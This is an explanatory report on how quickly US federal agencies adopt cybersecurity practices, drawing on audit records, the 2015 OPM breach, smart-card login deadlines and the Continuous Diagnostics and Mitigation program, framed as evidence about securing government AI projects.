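# How quickly US federal agencies adopt modern cybersecurity, and what their record predicts for state-run and lab-run AI projects

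## How a security practice becomes a duty for federal agencies

Federal cybersecurity in the United States is the protection of the computer systems that government agencies use to collect taxes, pay benefits, keep personnel files and do their other work. Each agency secures its own systems, under orders from the White House and with standards, tools and inspections from several other bodies. Those orders have become more specific since 2015, when the Office of Personnel Management (the government's human resources office) found that intruders had taken its records. Auditors have built a long public record of how quickly agencies carried out the orders. That record is also relevant to the newer question of whether a government that ran its own advanced AI project could protect it better than the frontier AI labs, the private companies that train the most capable models today.

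Most of the public evidence concerns civilian agencies, meaning executive agencies outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Auditors usually look at the largest of them, the 23 covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. The Defense Department is the 24th agency under that act.

### The practices

Six practices recur in the orders.

- Multi-factor authentication is a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password. Some kinds, such as a government smart card, resist phishing; a code sent by text message does not, because a fake website can trick the user into typing it in.
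- Least privilege means that each person and each program can reach only what the job requires.
- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on laptops and servers that records activity, flags suspicious behavior and lets defenders cut the machine off from the network.
- Central logging means collecting the activity records of many systems in one place and keeping them, so that investigators can search for an intruder and later reconstruct what the intruder did.
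- Patching is the installation of a vendor's fix for a software flaw, ideally before attackers use the flaw.
- Zero trust architecture is a design in which no user, device or network is trusted by default, even inside the agency's own walls. The system checks every request for access.

### One requirement, from order to audit

The rule on logins, for example, rests on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). The act, now codified in the U.S. Code (2024), requires each agency head to provide security "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach could cause. Congress left the choice of technology to others. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, the power to set security policy. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), makes sure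 agencies follow it. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* shows no change to this division of powers since January 2021.

In Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, President Joe Biden gave federal agencies 180 days, until November of that year, to adopt multi-factor authentication.

OMB turns such orders into working policy by memorandum. The most important one for logins is M-22-09, the federal zero trust strategy of January 2022, which requires agencies to check identity at each application and not just once at the edge of the network. OMB can issue or withdraw a memorandum without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 it dropped a government-wide rule that software vendors must attest to secure development practices, and told agencies to choose their own assurances (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*,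 2026). Four months later it replaced the 2021 memorandum on logging, and CyberScoop (2026) described the change as one of a series of revisions to Biden-era security guidance. Agency security chiefs must now give CISA and OMB an updated logging plan, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). A requirement can therefore change after an agency has spent several years working to meet it, which makes it harder to measure how long adoption takes.

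The technical detail comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST publishes the catalog of security controls, the method for sorting systems into low, moderate and high impact, and the guidance on what makes a login strong. It cannot give agencies orders, but its standards are binding because the Secretary of Commerce prescribes them and OMB oversees compliance. Guidance can take a while to reach systems. For example, NIST discourages making users change their passwords at fixed intervals, and OMB has told agencies to stop, but the yearly questionnaire still includes a question about how many of their systems do it.

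CISA supplies agencies with monitoring software and dashboards through its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program (CDM), and sets deadlines for particular tasks, such as patching, through binding operational directives.

The agency's head then delegates the work to a chief information officer, who designates a senior security officer, and both need staff and money. The money arrives slowly. In July 2024, OMB director Shalanda Young and National Cyber Director Harry Coker gave agencies the White House's security priorities for a fiscal year that began in October 2025 (Young and Coker, 2024, *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2026 Budget*). The wait can be longer for repairs. Young (2025) acknowledged in *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* that an agency might not receive funds to fix an auditor's finding until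 two or more years after the report. Starting in fiscal year 2022, OMB moved the auditors' due date from October to July so that findings could reach the people drafting the next budget.

Shared tools reduce an agency's costs only at first. When CISA buys a monitoring tool to meet a CDM requirement, it pays for the first year's licenses and maintenance and for the second year's maintenance. After that, a large agency has to plan for the expense and pay it from its own budget.

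Agencies report their progress by answering the questions in CISA's *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024), and the largest agencies do so every quarter. Agencies compile most of the answers themselves, but CISA fills in some from CDM data, such as the share of devices that agencies scan every seven days.

FISMA requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security every year. The evaluator is either the agency's inspector general, who works inside the agency but is not responsible for its programs, or an outside auditor whom the inspector general picks. Evaluators score each area of security on the five-level scale in CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). At Level 1 the agency improvises. At Level 2 it has written policies but follows them unevenly, and at Level 3 it follows them consistently. At Level 4 it also measures how well the policies work and makes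 changes in response. At Level 5 the practice is routine and the agency keeps it current as threats change. OMB regards Level 4 as effective security, but it lets an inspector general call a lower-scoring program effective if the score suits the agency's risks.

An "effective" rating is a judgment and cannot be read as a fixed mark that every agency has to clear. The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, which Congress created after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, has no servers of its own, only a group of laptops on a leased connection. Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) contains a contractor's scores for six areas of the Council's security program. Three of them (identifying assets and risks, responding to incidents, and recovering from them) scored between 3.5 and 3.67, which is Level 3, but the contractor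 rated all six areas effective and the program as a whole at Level 4. That may well be the right call for an agency with only a handful of laptops.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Cybersecurity* (2022) that inspectors general had found effective security programs at only 7 of the 23 civilian agencies in fiscal year 2020. It added that unclear guidance had made the ratings imprecise. GAO's review of fiscal year 2022, also titled *Cybersecurity*, reported 8 of 23. That increase is too small to distinguish from noise in the ratings.

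Audits also lag behind the events they describe. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) came out in July 2026, more than nine months after the end of the fiscal year it covers. Inspectors general at cabinet departments are issuing fewer audits and investigations, and three of their offices have lost at least a quarter of their staff, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*. OMB had planned to re-evaluate the questions used in the yearly evaluations for 2026, but in March 2026 OMB and the inspectors general's council told evaluators to reuse the 2025 questions.

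### Who can compel whom

CISA's directives are the closest thing in this system to a direct command. The law defines a binding operational directive as compulsory, and in an emergency the Secretary of Homeland Security can order an agency head to take any lawful action needed to protect a system. Since 2021 CISA has been able to hunt for intruders on civilian networks without asking the agency first. But it generally installs and runs tools only when an agency requests them, and OMB can revise or repeal a directive that departs from OMB's own policy. Inspectors general and GAO can publish findings and recommend changes, but they cannot make an agency act on them.

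An agency that misses a deadline mostly has to explain why, and FISMA sets no fine for being late. Under the 2021 order, an agency that could not finish the login work in 180 days had to send a written rationale to CISA, OMB and the president's national security adviser, then report its progress every 60 days until the work was done. In the regular questionnaire, agencies that miss the login targets must detail each system that still falls short, drawing on the lists of planned repairs they already keep.

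OMB has stronger powers under the U.S. Code, which lets its director use the budget process to hold an agency head accountable for technology spending, for example by recommending a smaller or larger budget. PolicyRisk's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, a plain-language guide to the statute, also lists restricting technology funds and naming an outside agent to handle the agency's technology contracts. A budget cut seems a poor punishment for an agency that is late because it lacks money. OMB's willingness to supervise agencies closely has also varied. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of an older GAO review, the number of agencies with which OMB coordinated on cybersecurity reviews fell from 24 to three over two fiscal years.

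### Civilian and national security systems

Almost none of this process applies to national security systems. The legal definition covers systems for intelligence work, military command, weapons and codebreaking, systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and any system that agencies must protect at all times under the rules for classified information. It excludes systems for routine business such as payroll, unless they are classified. Because the definition applies system by system, a civilian department that runs a classified network has both national security systems and ordinary ones.

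Agencies follow separate standards for national security systems, at the president's direction, and CISA's directives do not apply. For these systems, OMB keeps only its power to enforce accountability and its duty to report to Congress. Some Defense Department and intelligence systems fall outside the definition of a national security system, but their compromise would cripple the mission. OMB's policy powers over those systems pass to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, and CISA's directives do not apply to them either.

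National security systems still get a yearly evaluation, but the agency head chooses who performs it and OMB receives only a summary. As a result, much less reaches the public. GAO left the Defense Department out of its analysis of performance data because the department had classified the figures. In July 2026 the watchdog for the department, now called the Department of War (DoW), published DoW OIG's *Management Advisory* (2026) on FISMA compliance and warned that the results did not fully represent the department's overall rating. A state-run AI project that kept its work on classified systems would be in this category, where outsiders have the least information.

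### Four meanings of "adoption"

Officials and journalists use "adoption" to mean at least four different things, and the following sections identify which one each figure measures.

In the weakest form of adoption, an agency has written a policy or a schedule but may have done little else. The Small Business Administration was in roughly this position in fiscal year 2025, when its inspector general reported that the agency "has defined policies but it has not consistently implemented them," as quoted by FedScoop. The agency fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas.

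A tool can also count as adopted because the agency has bought it. Progress reports often include contracts and license counts because they are easy to verify. These show that the agency paid for the tool, but it provides no protection until it is installed.

Full deployment is a harder test, and whether an agency passes depends largely on how strictly one counts. The federal questionnaire is fairly strict about logins. An agency may count a system as using phishing-resistant authentication only if the system enforces it, including in every application inside the system. A system that offers the stronger login but still accepts passwords is counted separately. The weak point is the total that the agency measures its deployment against, because it cannot count a laptop it does not know it has. In fiscal year 2025 CISA was due to begin comparing its automated count of machines running EDR with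 the numbers that agencies entered by hand, partly to find out how far it could trust its own automated data.

Finally, adoption can mean that the tool stops or detects attacks. This matters most and is the hardest to establish from public documents. The best evidence comes from real incidents and from tests in which authorized hackers try to break in. Even a Level 4 rating, which means that an agency measures its own effectiveness and responds to the results, is a good sign but doesn't show that an intruder would fail.

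Any estimate of adoption speed depends on what counts as adoption. The adoption lag is the time between a practice becoming available, or a president or OMB ordering it, and its verified use. An agency that signs a contract within a year and takes four more to cover its last server has a lag of one year if signing counts as adoption, or five if only full coverage does.

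## Login security and the OPM breach of 2015

President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to adopt smart-card login in 2004. Ten years later the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) still did not require a card for any of its 47 major applications. By then an intruder with a contractor's login details was inside its network, copying the files of people who had gone through background checks for government work.

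### How the breach unfolded

The fullest public account of the breach is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the committee's Republican staff. Robinson's *The final word on the OPM breach?* (2016) notes that the committee's Democrats rejected at least some of the report, so the report's dates are probably more reliable than its judgments about blame.

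Intruders first got into OPM's systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM found out only on March 20, 2014, when US-CERT, the Homeland Security Department's computer emergency team, told it that data was leaving the network. Krebs on Security (2016) recounted the next thirteen months from the congressional committee's timeline. OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder to gather intelligence. On May 7, while they were watching, a second intruder posed as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations for OPM, and logged in with KeyPoint credentials. This intruder installed malware and created a backdoor, a hidden way to return.

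Meanwhile, the first intruder was getting close to the background-investigation files and had installed keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' workstations. On May 27, OPM carried out an eviction it called the "Big Bang." It was confident that the eviction had worked, but it had removed only the intruder it knew about.

The second intruder copied the background-investigation files in July and August 2014, copied the personnel records in December, and began taking fingerprint data on March 26, 2015. OPM found the first sign of this intruder on April 15, more than eleven months after the KeyPoint login. CBS News credited the discovery to a contract employee, who traced the stolen material to an internet address.

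OPM disclosed the thefts in two announcements, in June and July 2015. In December, the Defense Department finished the first round of notices to the larger group of victims. The committee accused OPM of misleading the public about the extent of the damage.

The intruders took about 4.2 million personnel records and the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million people's fingerprints. Background files can cover an applicant's drug use, debts and mental health treatment. Krebs on Security noted that observers widely attributed the theft to hackers working with the Chinese government, and that the CIA later withdrew officers from the Beijing embassy. The CIA ran its own background checks, so anyone with OPM's files could look for embassy staff who were missing from them.

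Even these totals may be incomplete. The committee's staff wrote that OPM had kept such poor records of network activity that the country will never know with complete certainty which documents the hackers took (quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*, 2016).

### What was missing

A federal smart card, or Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, contains a chip that holds a secret key. The user puts the card in a reader and types a PIN, which unlocks the chip. The computer sends the card a fresh random number, the card signs the number with its key, and the computer checks the signature. Because the key never leaves the card, an intruder who has stolen a password or recorded every keystroke still can't log in from another machine.

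A card requirement would therefore have been a serious obstacle on May 7, 2014. Federal Times' *Cyber sprint increases use of two factor authentication* (2015) listed the lack of two-factor login among the main reasons the stolen KeyPoint credentials worked. The committee went further and claimed that OPM's introduction of two-factor login for remote users, which it dated to early 2015, would have ended the intruder's access. This is less convincing, because by 2015 the intruder had a backdoor, which can bypass the login screen, and the fingerprint theft began in late March.

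The public documents also conflict on whether remote users already needed a card. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014), based on work between April and September 2014, describes OPM's virtual private network (the encrypted connection for remote users) as requiring a smart card and a password. The documents may conflict because people could get around this rule. FedScoop quoted a later audit as saying that in early fiscal year 2016 OPM closed a loophole that had let users on devices that OPM had not issued reach the network without a card. No public source confirms that the KeyPoint intruder came in that way.

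Other agencies besides OPM were also exposed to stolen passwords. According to SecureIDNews' *U.S. Federal agencies lagging with PIV, strong authentication* (2015), US-CERT judged that 52 percent of civilian agencies' cyber incidents in fiscal year 2014 were related to strong authentication or could have been prevented by it, down from 65 percent the year before.

Network segmentation would probably not have kept the intruder out, but it would have slowed the move from a contractor's account to the clearance files and given defenders more chances to notice. It divides a network into zones, so that an intruder in one zone has to break in again to reach the next. Over 65 percent of the systems OPM ran itself sat on two shared support systems and were exposed to any weakness in them. The stolen personnel records were in an Interior Department data center, so the damage also reached beyond OPM's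 own buildings.

Encryption would have been of limited help. It protects a stolen disk or a copied database file if the thief lacks the key, but a system normally decrypts records for an authorized user who logs in with valid credentials. These intruders had such credentials, and they also targeted administrators' keystrokes.

The fourth gap was that OPM had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices. Its central monitoring tool received data from only about 80 percent of its major systems, and those systems sent so much that analysts faced a backlog of false alarms. An inventory does not stop an intruder by itself, but without one OPM could not have been sure that it had checked every machine when it tried to clear its network in May 2014.

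### The warnings

The inspector general had been reporting weaknesses in how OPM managed security since fiscal year 2007. Much of the problem was organizational, since the people responsible for securing the major systems reported to the offices that owned them. Many were not certified security professionals and did the work alongside another job. OPM's director ordered a move to a central team of specialists in 2012. A year later the team had three members covering 17 of the 47 systems, and budget restrictions were delaying the remaining hires, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2013*.

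The 2014 audit focused on authorizations. Before an agency runs a system, it is supposed to assess the system's security controls, after which a senior official formally accepts the remaining risk. OPM had to repeat the exercise every three years. In fiscal year 2014 it was due for 21 systems, and OPM missed the deadline on 11 of them. These included both of the shared support systems and two systems belonging to the office that ran background investigations. (One of the 11 belonged to the inspector general's own office.)

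The inspector general thought a core cause was that running a system without an authorization had no consequences, and recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down. OPM's chief information officer replied that the agency would work to keep authorizations current without interrupting its operations, and disputed that the lapse was a "material weakness," the auditors' term for the most serious kind of finding. Of the 47 systems, 38 also had fixes more than 120 days overdue.

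That report could have prevented at most part of the theft, because it came out on November 12, 2014, after attackers had taken the background-investigation files but before they took the personnel records and fingerprints. The older warnings matter more, because the inspector general had been recommending smart-card login for OPM's major systems since 2012. A current authorization is partly paperwork and would not have stopped an attacker from using a stolen password, although a thorough assessment might have drawn attention to the missing card requirement.

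The authorization problem got worse after the breach. In April 2015, the month OPM found the second intruder, its chief information officer extended every authorization that had expired or would expire through September 2016, according to the next audit, as quoted by beSpacific. That left as many as 23 systems without a valid authorization, more than twice the previous year's number, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for fiscal year 2015. OPM had some reason for the extensions, since it was rebuilding its network and did not want to assess systems it was about to replace. A year later, 18 systems still lacked a valid authorization, Edwards (2016) reported in *Inspector General*.

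The House staff blamed the breach on "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack*. The unanswered warnings support that, but hiring also stalled for lack of budget, which suggests money played some part.

### The adoption lag for smart-card login

Bush's order, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12 (HSPD-12), called for a standard identity card that would give federal employees and contractors access to both buildings and computer systems. In 2011 OMB told agencies to upgrade their existing computer systems to accept the cards by the start of fiscal year 2012, in October 2011, and not to spend technology refresh money on other work until they had done so. OPM did not start requiring the cards for network access until partway through that fiscal year.

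| Date | Smart-card login at OPM |
|---|---|
| 2004 | HSPD-12 orders a common card for buildings and computers |
| October 2011 | OMB's deadline for existing systems |
| September 2014 | Over 95% of workstations require the card to reach the network; none of 47 major applications does |
| Fiscal year 2016 | 2 of 46 major applications enforce the card |
| Fiscal year 2022 | The inspector general reports that OPM enforces card login |

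OPM took about ten years from the 2004 order to require cards at nearly all its workstations, and more than twelve to require them for applications. The figure for applications could be as high as about eighteen years if the finding in the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2022) covers applications as well as the network, but its brief wording leaves this unclear. Measured from OMB's deadline, OPM was between five and eleven years late on applications.

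If a card protects only the network, an intruder who gets onto the network by some other route can still open an application with a stolen password.

### The 30-day sprint

In June 2015, shortly after OPM's first announcement, OMB began a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint." Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, told agencies to patch critical flaws immediately, cut the number of privileged users (administrators and others with special powers over a system) and adopt smart cards or an equivalent much faster.

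Scott published the results at the end of July, in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*.

| Share of civilian agency users with strong authentication | Last quarterly report before the sprint | End of sprint |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 42% | 72% |
| Privileged users | 33% | nearly 75% |

By October 30 the figure for all users had passed 80 percent (Scott 2015, *Modernizing Federal Cybersecurity*). JD Supra's *White House cyber sprint results are in* reported that fourteen agencies met the sprint's login goal and ten missed it. The totals leave out the Defense Department, which is large enough to shift the average. The starting figures come from the agencies' previous quarterly reports, so some of the gain may predate the sprint. Even so, the gain was very large, given that a push begun in 2011 had stalled at 42 percent.

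The most likely reason for the speed is that agencies had already done much of the slow work. They had spent years issuing cards, and many offices only had to stop accepting passwords at the network login. That can mostly involve changing settings and putting up with complaints from users. OPM's figures fit this explanation, since before the sprint it had cards working at nearly all its workstations but for none of its applications.

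Pressure from senior officials probably explains much of the rest of the jump. Agencies had been posting their login figures every quarter since 2011, so publicity alone can't explain it. But in the summer of 2015 they also had a deadline of weeks, a White House official who was following the numbers, and the example of OPM, where an acting director had replaced Katherine Archuleta by July 21.

Scott blamed the poor state of federal networks on decades of underfunding and uncertain budgets. That may be true of old systems that need rebuilding, but it does not explain the login figures well, because agencies made most of this gain while Scott was still asking Congress to approve the extra cybersecurity money in the 2016 budget.

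The gains were real but fairly limited, and Scott did not claim otherwise. He wrote that the plan that followed the sprint "does not re-architect the house." An expert quoted in Federal News Network's *Analysis of Preliminary Results of 30-day cyber sprint* (2015) wanted every application on every system to stop using passwords. A year after the sprint, two of OPM's 46 applications enforced the card, though OPM had more reason to hurry than anyone. JD Supra pointed out that the July results did not include outcomes for the orders on patching, scanning for intruders or limiting privileged users. The Transportation Department was among the agencies that brought cards to nearly 95 percent of their privileged users, and its Office of Inspector General used the title of *FISMA 2015* (2015) to report both a "major success" with smart cards and persistent problems in other areas.

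Three years after the breach, a White House review rated roughly three-quarters of agency security programs "at risk" or "at high risk." Only 27 percent of agencies could detect and investigate attempts to access large amounts of their data, according to PubKGroup's *White House* summary. OPM had suffered this kind of theft. Agencies still had not finished securing their logins when President Biden issued his 2021 order, and in 2022 OMB raised the standard to logins that resist phishing.

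### OPM ten years later

The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) found that none of the ten areas of OPM's security program reached Level 4, which OMB regards as effective. The program as a whole was at Level 2, meaning that policies were written but unevenly followed.

OPM's login security is stronger than most of its security program. The agency scored Level 3 on multi-factor authentication for both ordinary and privileged users and on the management of privileged accounts, and its public-facing systems consistently use phishing-resistant methods. It reached Level 4 on four of the 25 measures: the inventory of major systems, risk policy, the central tool for tracking risks, and the handling of incidents once it has found them.

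OPM now has the hardware inventory it lacked in 2014. The inspector general still rated it at Level 1 in 2022, with a finding open since 2019. By 2025 it had reached Level 3, and OPM was reporting all its devices to CISA's monitoring program, CDM. The software and data inventories were still at Level 1, the software inventory partly because a project to build a central registry was canceled.

Some of the other findings resembled problems OPM had in 2014. Nineteen of the 55 systems the auditors examined did not meet OMB's basic logging requirement, which had been due in August 2022. OPM objected that it was following a phased plan, had started with its most valuable systems and its financial systems, and would finish by the end of fiscal year 2026. Three systems had weaknesses in how they encrypted data in transit, and one of them had gone unfixed since fiscal year 2022. OPM's own tests had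 found more than 740 security controls that 35 systems met only partly or not at all, but it had only 208 open repair plans. OPM replied that it now tracked only significant findings, to reduce paperwork and save staff time.

The overall rating was down from Level 3, where the OPM Office of the Inspector General had put the agency in fiscal years 2022 through 2024. OPM narrowly missed Level 3, with an average score of 2.49 when it needed 2.50. The questions had also changed, with a new area for governance. But rounding and new questions explain only part of the decline. In its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2023), the office rated incident response at Level 4 and found that OPM had working procedures for its software inventory. OPM had also closed 27 of the previous year's 29 recommendations, which the auditors called "an exceptional achievement." Two years later,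 incident response was at Level 3, and the auditors were again asking OPM to write procedures for listing its software.

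## Knowing what is on the network: the CDM program

When OPM tried to clear its network of intruders in May 2014, it had no complete list of machines to check. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had started Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a program meant to give agencies such a list. In November 2013, OMB ordered agencies to monitor the security of their systems continuously. CISA, part of DHS, now runs CDM.

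An agency can't patch a server or install EDR on it without knowing the server exists, so most of the other practices depend on this one.

### From sensor to dashboard

When an employee connects a laptop to an agency's network, a scanning tool detects it, and other tools record its programs, its settings and any known flaws. The tools send this information to a collection point, where software compares it with what the agency or the government requires. The agency's own dashboard then shows security staff the gaps and alerts them to the most urgent ones. A federal dashboard at CISA queries the agency dashboards, which gives CISA and OMB a view of the whole civilian government.

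The required settings come from federal benchmarks, though an agency may vary them to suit its work. The dashboards also use the findings to calculate a risk score called AWARE. The score for a software flaw depends on factors such as the harm it could do, how long it has been there and whether it affects a high-impact system. CISA uses the scores to compare agencies, and agencies are supposed to use them to fix their worst problems first.

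In 2020 the federal dashboard received only summaries from the agencies. CISA later ordered an upgrade, due in April 2023, to give its analysts access to detailed records. CISA might learn from a summary that an agency has 200 vulnerable servers, but it needs the detailed records to know which ones.

### Who installs the tools and who pays

DHS divides CDM into four areas.

- Asset management covers the devices and software on the network, their settings and their known flaws.
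- Identity and access management covers who can use the network and what each person may do there.
- Network security management covers activity on the network, including how the agency detects and contains an incident.
- Data protection management covers how the agency guards stored and transmitted data and prevents leaks.

DHS and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, arrange the contracts. Contractors known as integrators, such as Booz Allen Hamilton and ManTech, then install and configure the tools on agencies' networks. An agency may use its own tools if they meet the program's requirements.

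DHS pays for the initial installation of CDM tools. Small agencies that use CISA's shared service never pay for upkeep, but large ones eventually do. When GAO surveyed the 23 large civilian agencies for a 2025 review, 15 reported difficulty with the cost of running and maintaining the tools. One complaint was that license renewals did not line up with the federal budget cycle.

According to GAO, the Indian Health Service's license for its vulnerability scanner expired around June 2019, and the agency did not get a new one until October. In between, it could not update the scanner to detect newly discovered flaws.

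In January 2020 DHS estimated that CDM would cost $10.9 billion through 2031, including what agencies spend on upkeep. That averages somewhat less than $600 million a year over the life of the program. In 2025 GAO gave a figure of about $10 billion, but it took that from its own 2020 report.

### Missed dates

DHS originally planned to introduce the areas in phases. The dates below come from DHS OIG's *DHS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation Program* (2021).

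| Stage | First target | Target as of late 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset management | June 2016 | March 2019 |
| Identity and access management | September 2016 | September 2019 |
| Both of these and network security, fully working | June 2018 | September 2022 |

In June 2018, when the whole system was first due, most participating agencies had not fully implemented any phase. That year the program office stopped requiring agencies to work in phases and let them work on all four areas at once.

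DHS also fell behind in its own offices. It wanted all its component agencies to use one set of tools, which would have cut costs and made their data compatible. Many preferred the tools they already had, and DHS OIG found that the department "did not, or could not," hold them to the plan. The first dashboard crashed shortly after deployment, and DHS could not identify the cause or recover the dashboard.

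DHS spent $70 million on common tools before giving up on that approach in May 2019, and its total spending on the internal rollout passed $180 million by 2020. But in March 2020 its new dashboard showed less than half of the required asset data. The auditors also found security flaws on the CDM servers, partly because DHS had not made clear who should patch them. MeriTalk reported in 2021 that the department had since acted on several of the auditors' recommendations.

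DHS's components did not adopt the common tools, even though DHS had advantages that other agencies lacked. It ran the government-wide program, it had plenty of money, and its deputy secretary supported the tools.

### One laptop, two records

In its 2020 review, GAO examined the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. It chose them because they and their parent departments were among the furthest along in buying CDM tools. Three agencies cannot represent the whole government, but this selection probably favored the program.

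All three had installed tools and a dashboard and reported finding hardware they had not known about, but none had met all the key requirements for asset management. The most basic problem was that their tools did not give each device a single unique identifier. At one agency, about 40 percent of the devices in one part of its network had two or more identifiers.

An office with ten laptops can end up with eleven in its inventory if one is counted twice. This happens when a network scanner records the laptop by its network address, a program installed on it records it by serial number, and the inventory software doesn't match the two records.

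Now suppose this laptop has a serious flaw and a technician patches it. The installed program reports the fix, but the scanner's record may still show the flaw, especially if the laptop's network address has since changed. The dashboard then shows ten safe laptops and a vulnerable eleventh that does not exist. The office's patching rate appears as 91 percent instead of 100 percent, its risk score is too high, and staff may waste time looking for the extra laptop.

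The opposite error is more dangerous. If the tools miss one of the ten laptops and count another twice, the inventory still comes to ten. That matches the office's purchase records, so nobody looks for the missed laptop.

Other gaps made the data worse. None of the three agencies' CDM tools recorded when someone had fixed a flaw, so staff could spend time on problems that no longer existed. At the Small Business Administration, the software-inventory tools made devices crash, and the agency did not deploy them. The FAA had about 200 systems but had linked its hardware to only six of them in the CDM tools. (It planned to add about six more, and argued that these twelve supported all the others.)

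As a result, none of the three used its CDM dashboard to make security decisions. The FAA blamed the quality of the data and relied on other tools. DHS had already concluded that the agency dashboards had widespread operational problems, and in late 2019 it awarded a contract to replace them.

GAO also interviewed officials at these agencies, their two parent departments and three others. All of them had underestimated or not fully planned for the staff time and money CDM would take. Officials at five agencies said they had no direct control over the contractor working on their network and had to take problems to DHS. Five also said the contractors' later staff were less expert than those who started the work.

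OMB told GAO that the same shortcomings might exist across the government. GAO thought this possible but limited its recommendations to the agencies it had examined. By 2025 DHS had carried out all six of its recommendations, and the FAA and the Small Business Administration had carried out theirs. The Indian Health Service had carried out one of its three. OMB appears to have been right that the shortcomings were widespread, since 16 of the 23 large agencies in the 2025 survey reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices.

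### Orders to keep the inventory current

CISA turned to compulsory orders after the SolarWinds intrusions, which compromised at least nine federal agencies. In October 2022, CISA said the intrusions had made clear how little it could see of the risks on civilian networks, and the same day it issued a directive with specific deadlines.

Under CISA's *BOD 23-01*, by April 3, 2023 civilian agencies had to do the following:

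- search automatically for devices every seven days;
- begin a check of every device they find for known flaws every 14 days;
- start sending the results to their CDM dashboard within 72 hours;
- be able to start a special search within 72 hours of a request from CISA.

The directive covers servers, laptops, routers, printers and anything else with a network address, including equipment in the cloud. It excludes software services that an outside company manages and short-lived computing environments, which may exist for only minutes.

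These intervals are much easier to check than a general duty to keep an inventory. But an agency can scan every seven days and still have duplicate records or miss a device its tools can't reach. Agencies had six months to comply, but CISA asked them to report obstacles and expected completion dates for up to 18 months, which suggests it expected some to be late. CISA must report agencies' performance to senior officials every year, though the directive doesn't require it to publish the results.

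### Twenty-three agencies in 2025

GAO published a broader review in June 2025. It compared the program's documents with CDM's goals, interviewed officials, and sent a questionnaire to the 23 large civilian agencies, all of which answered.

| Answer | Agencies, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| CDM helped reduce the agency's exposure to attack | 22 |
| CDM improved incident response at least somewhat | 14 |
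| Network security and data protection areas not fully implemented | 21 |
| Problems with data quality or with combining data | 20 |
| Problems with hardware inventories, such as duplicates | 16 |
| CDM data needed manual correction for FISMA reports | 7 |

GAO concluded that CDM was meeting its goals of reducing agencies' exposure and improving their response to incidents, but only partly meeting its other two goals of giving a clearer view of federal security and simplifying FISMA reporting.

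The favorable conclusions rest heavily on opinion. GAO sent the questions to each agency's CDM experts, who may think well of a program they work on. The question about exposure offered four grades of "helpful" and one negative answer, "not at all helpful," so the 22 positive answers could include some lukewarm ones. GAO did not measure whether agencies using CDM suffered fewer intrusions or fixed flaws sooner. The rating for incident response seems generous, since nine agencies did not report an improvement. But at least four of those nine were using their own response tools, as the program allows.

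The answers about unfinished work are more convincing, because officials have little reason to understate their own agency's progress. But they have a reason to blame someone else for delays, and officials at several agencies said they were waiting for guidance from CISA.

CDM was supposed to automate much of the FISMA reporting, but seven agencies corrected their data by hand. Three said they had to make corrections every time, and the other four did so between 20 and 50 percent of the time. Four agencies said CDM had automated part of the work.

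GAO also asked agencies how many of their computers, phones and network devices CDM could find, but did not include the answers in its report. They would have measured coverage better than most of the published figures. OMB requires agencies to report at least 90 percent of government-issued equipment through CDM.

CDM also had a gap in its coverage of the cloud. In its 2022 zero trust strategy, OMB had told CISA to adapt CDM for the cloud, but five agencies said in the survey that CDM did not help them manage cloud equipment at all. CISA officials told GAO that uncertain funding made it hard to set dates for the work.

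### Changes in 2026

DHS accepted all four recommendations in the 2025 review, but in May 2026 GAO still listed every one as open. DHS's own deadline for guidance on network security and data protection had not yet arrived. DHS had promised to finish its work on data quality and cloud equipment by the end of April, but in May it said the next data quality plan would come out by the fourth quarter of 2026. It had designed a set of cloud tools and was looking for the first agencies to try them.

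GAO wants milestones for improving data quality. DHS replied that improvements "are not milestone-driven activities" because agencies and CISA have to keep correcting the data. That is partly true, since the devices on a network change constantly. But some of these errors go back to at least 2020, and without milestones it is difficult to show that DHS is late in fixing them.

Matt House, who manages CDM, gave a more positive account in June. He said CISA had brought every agency onto the dashboard, according to MeriTalk's *CISA’s CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment*. This is an achievement given how much the agencies differ in size, but a connection to the dashboard doesn't guarantee that the data is right.

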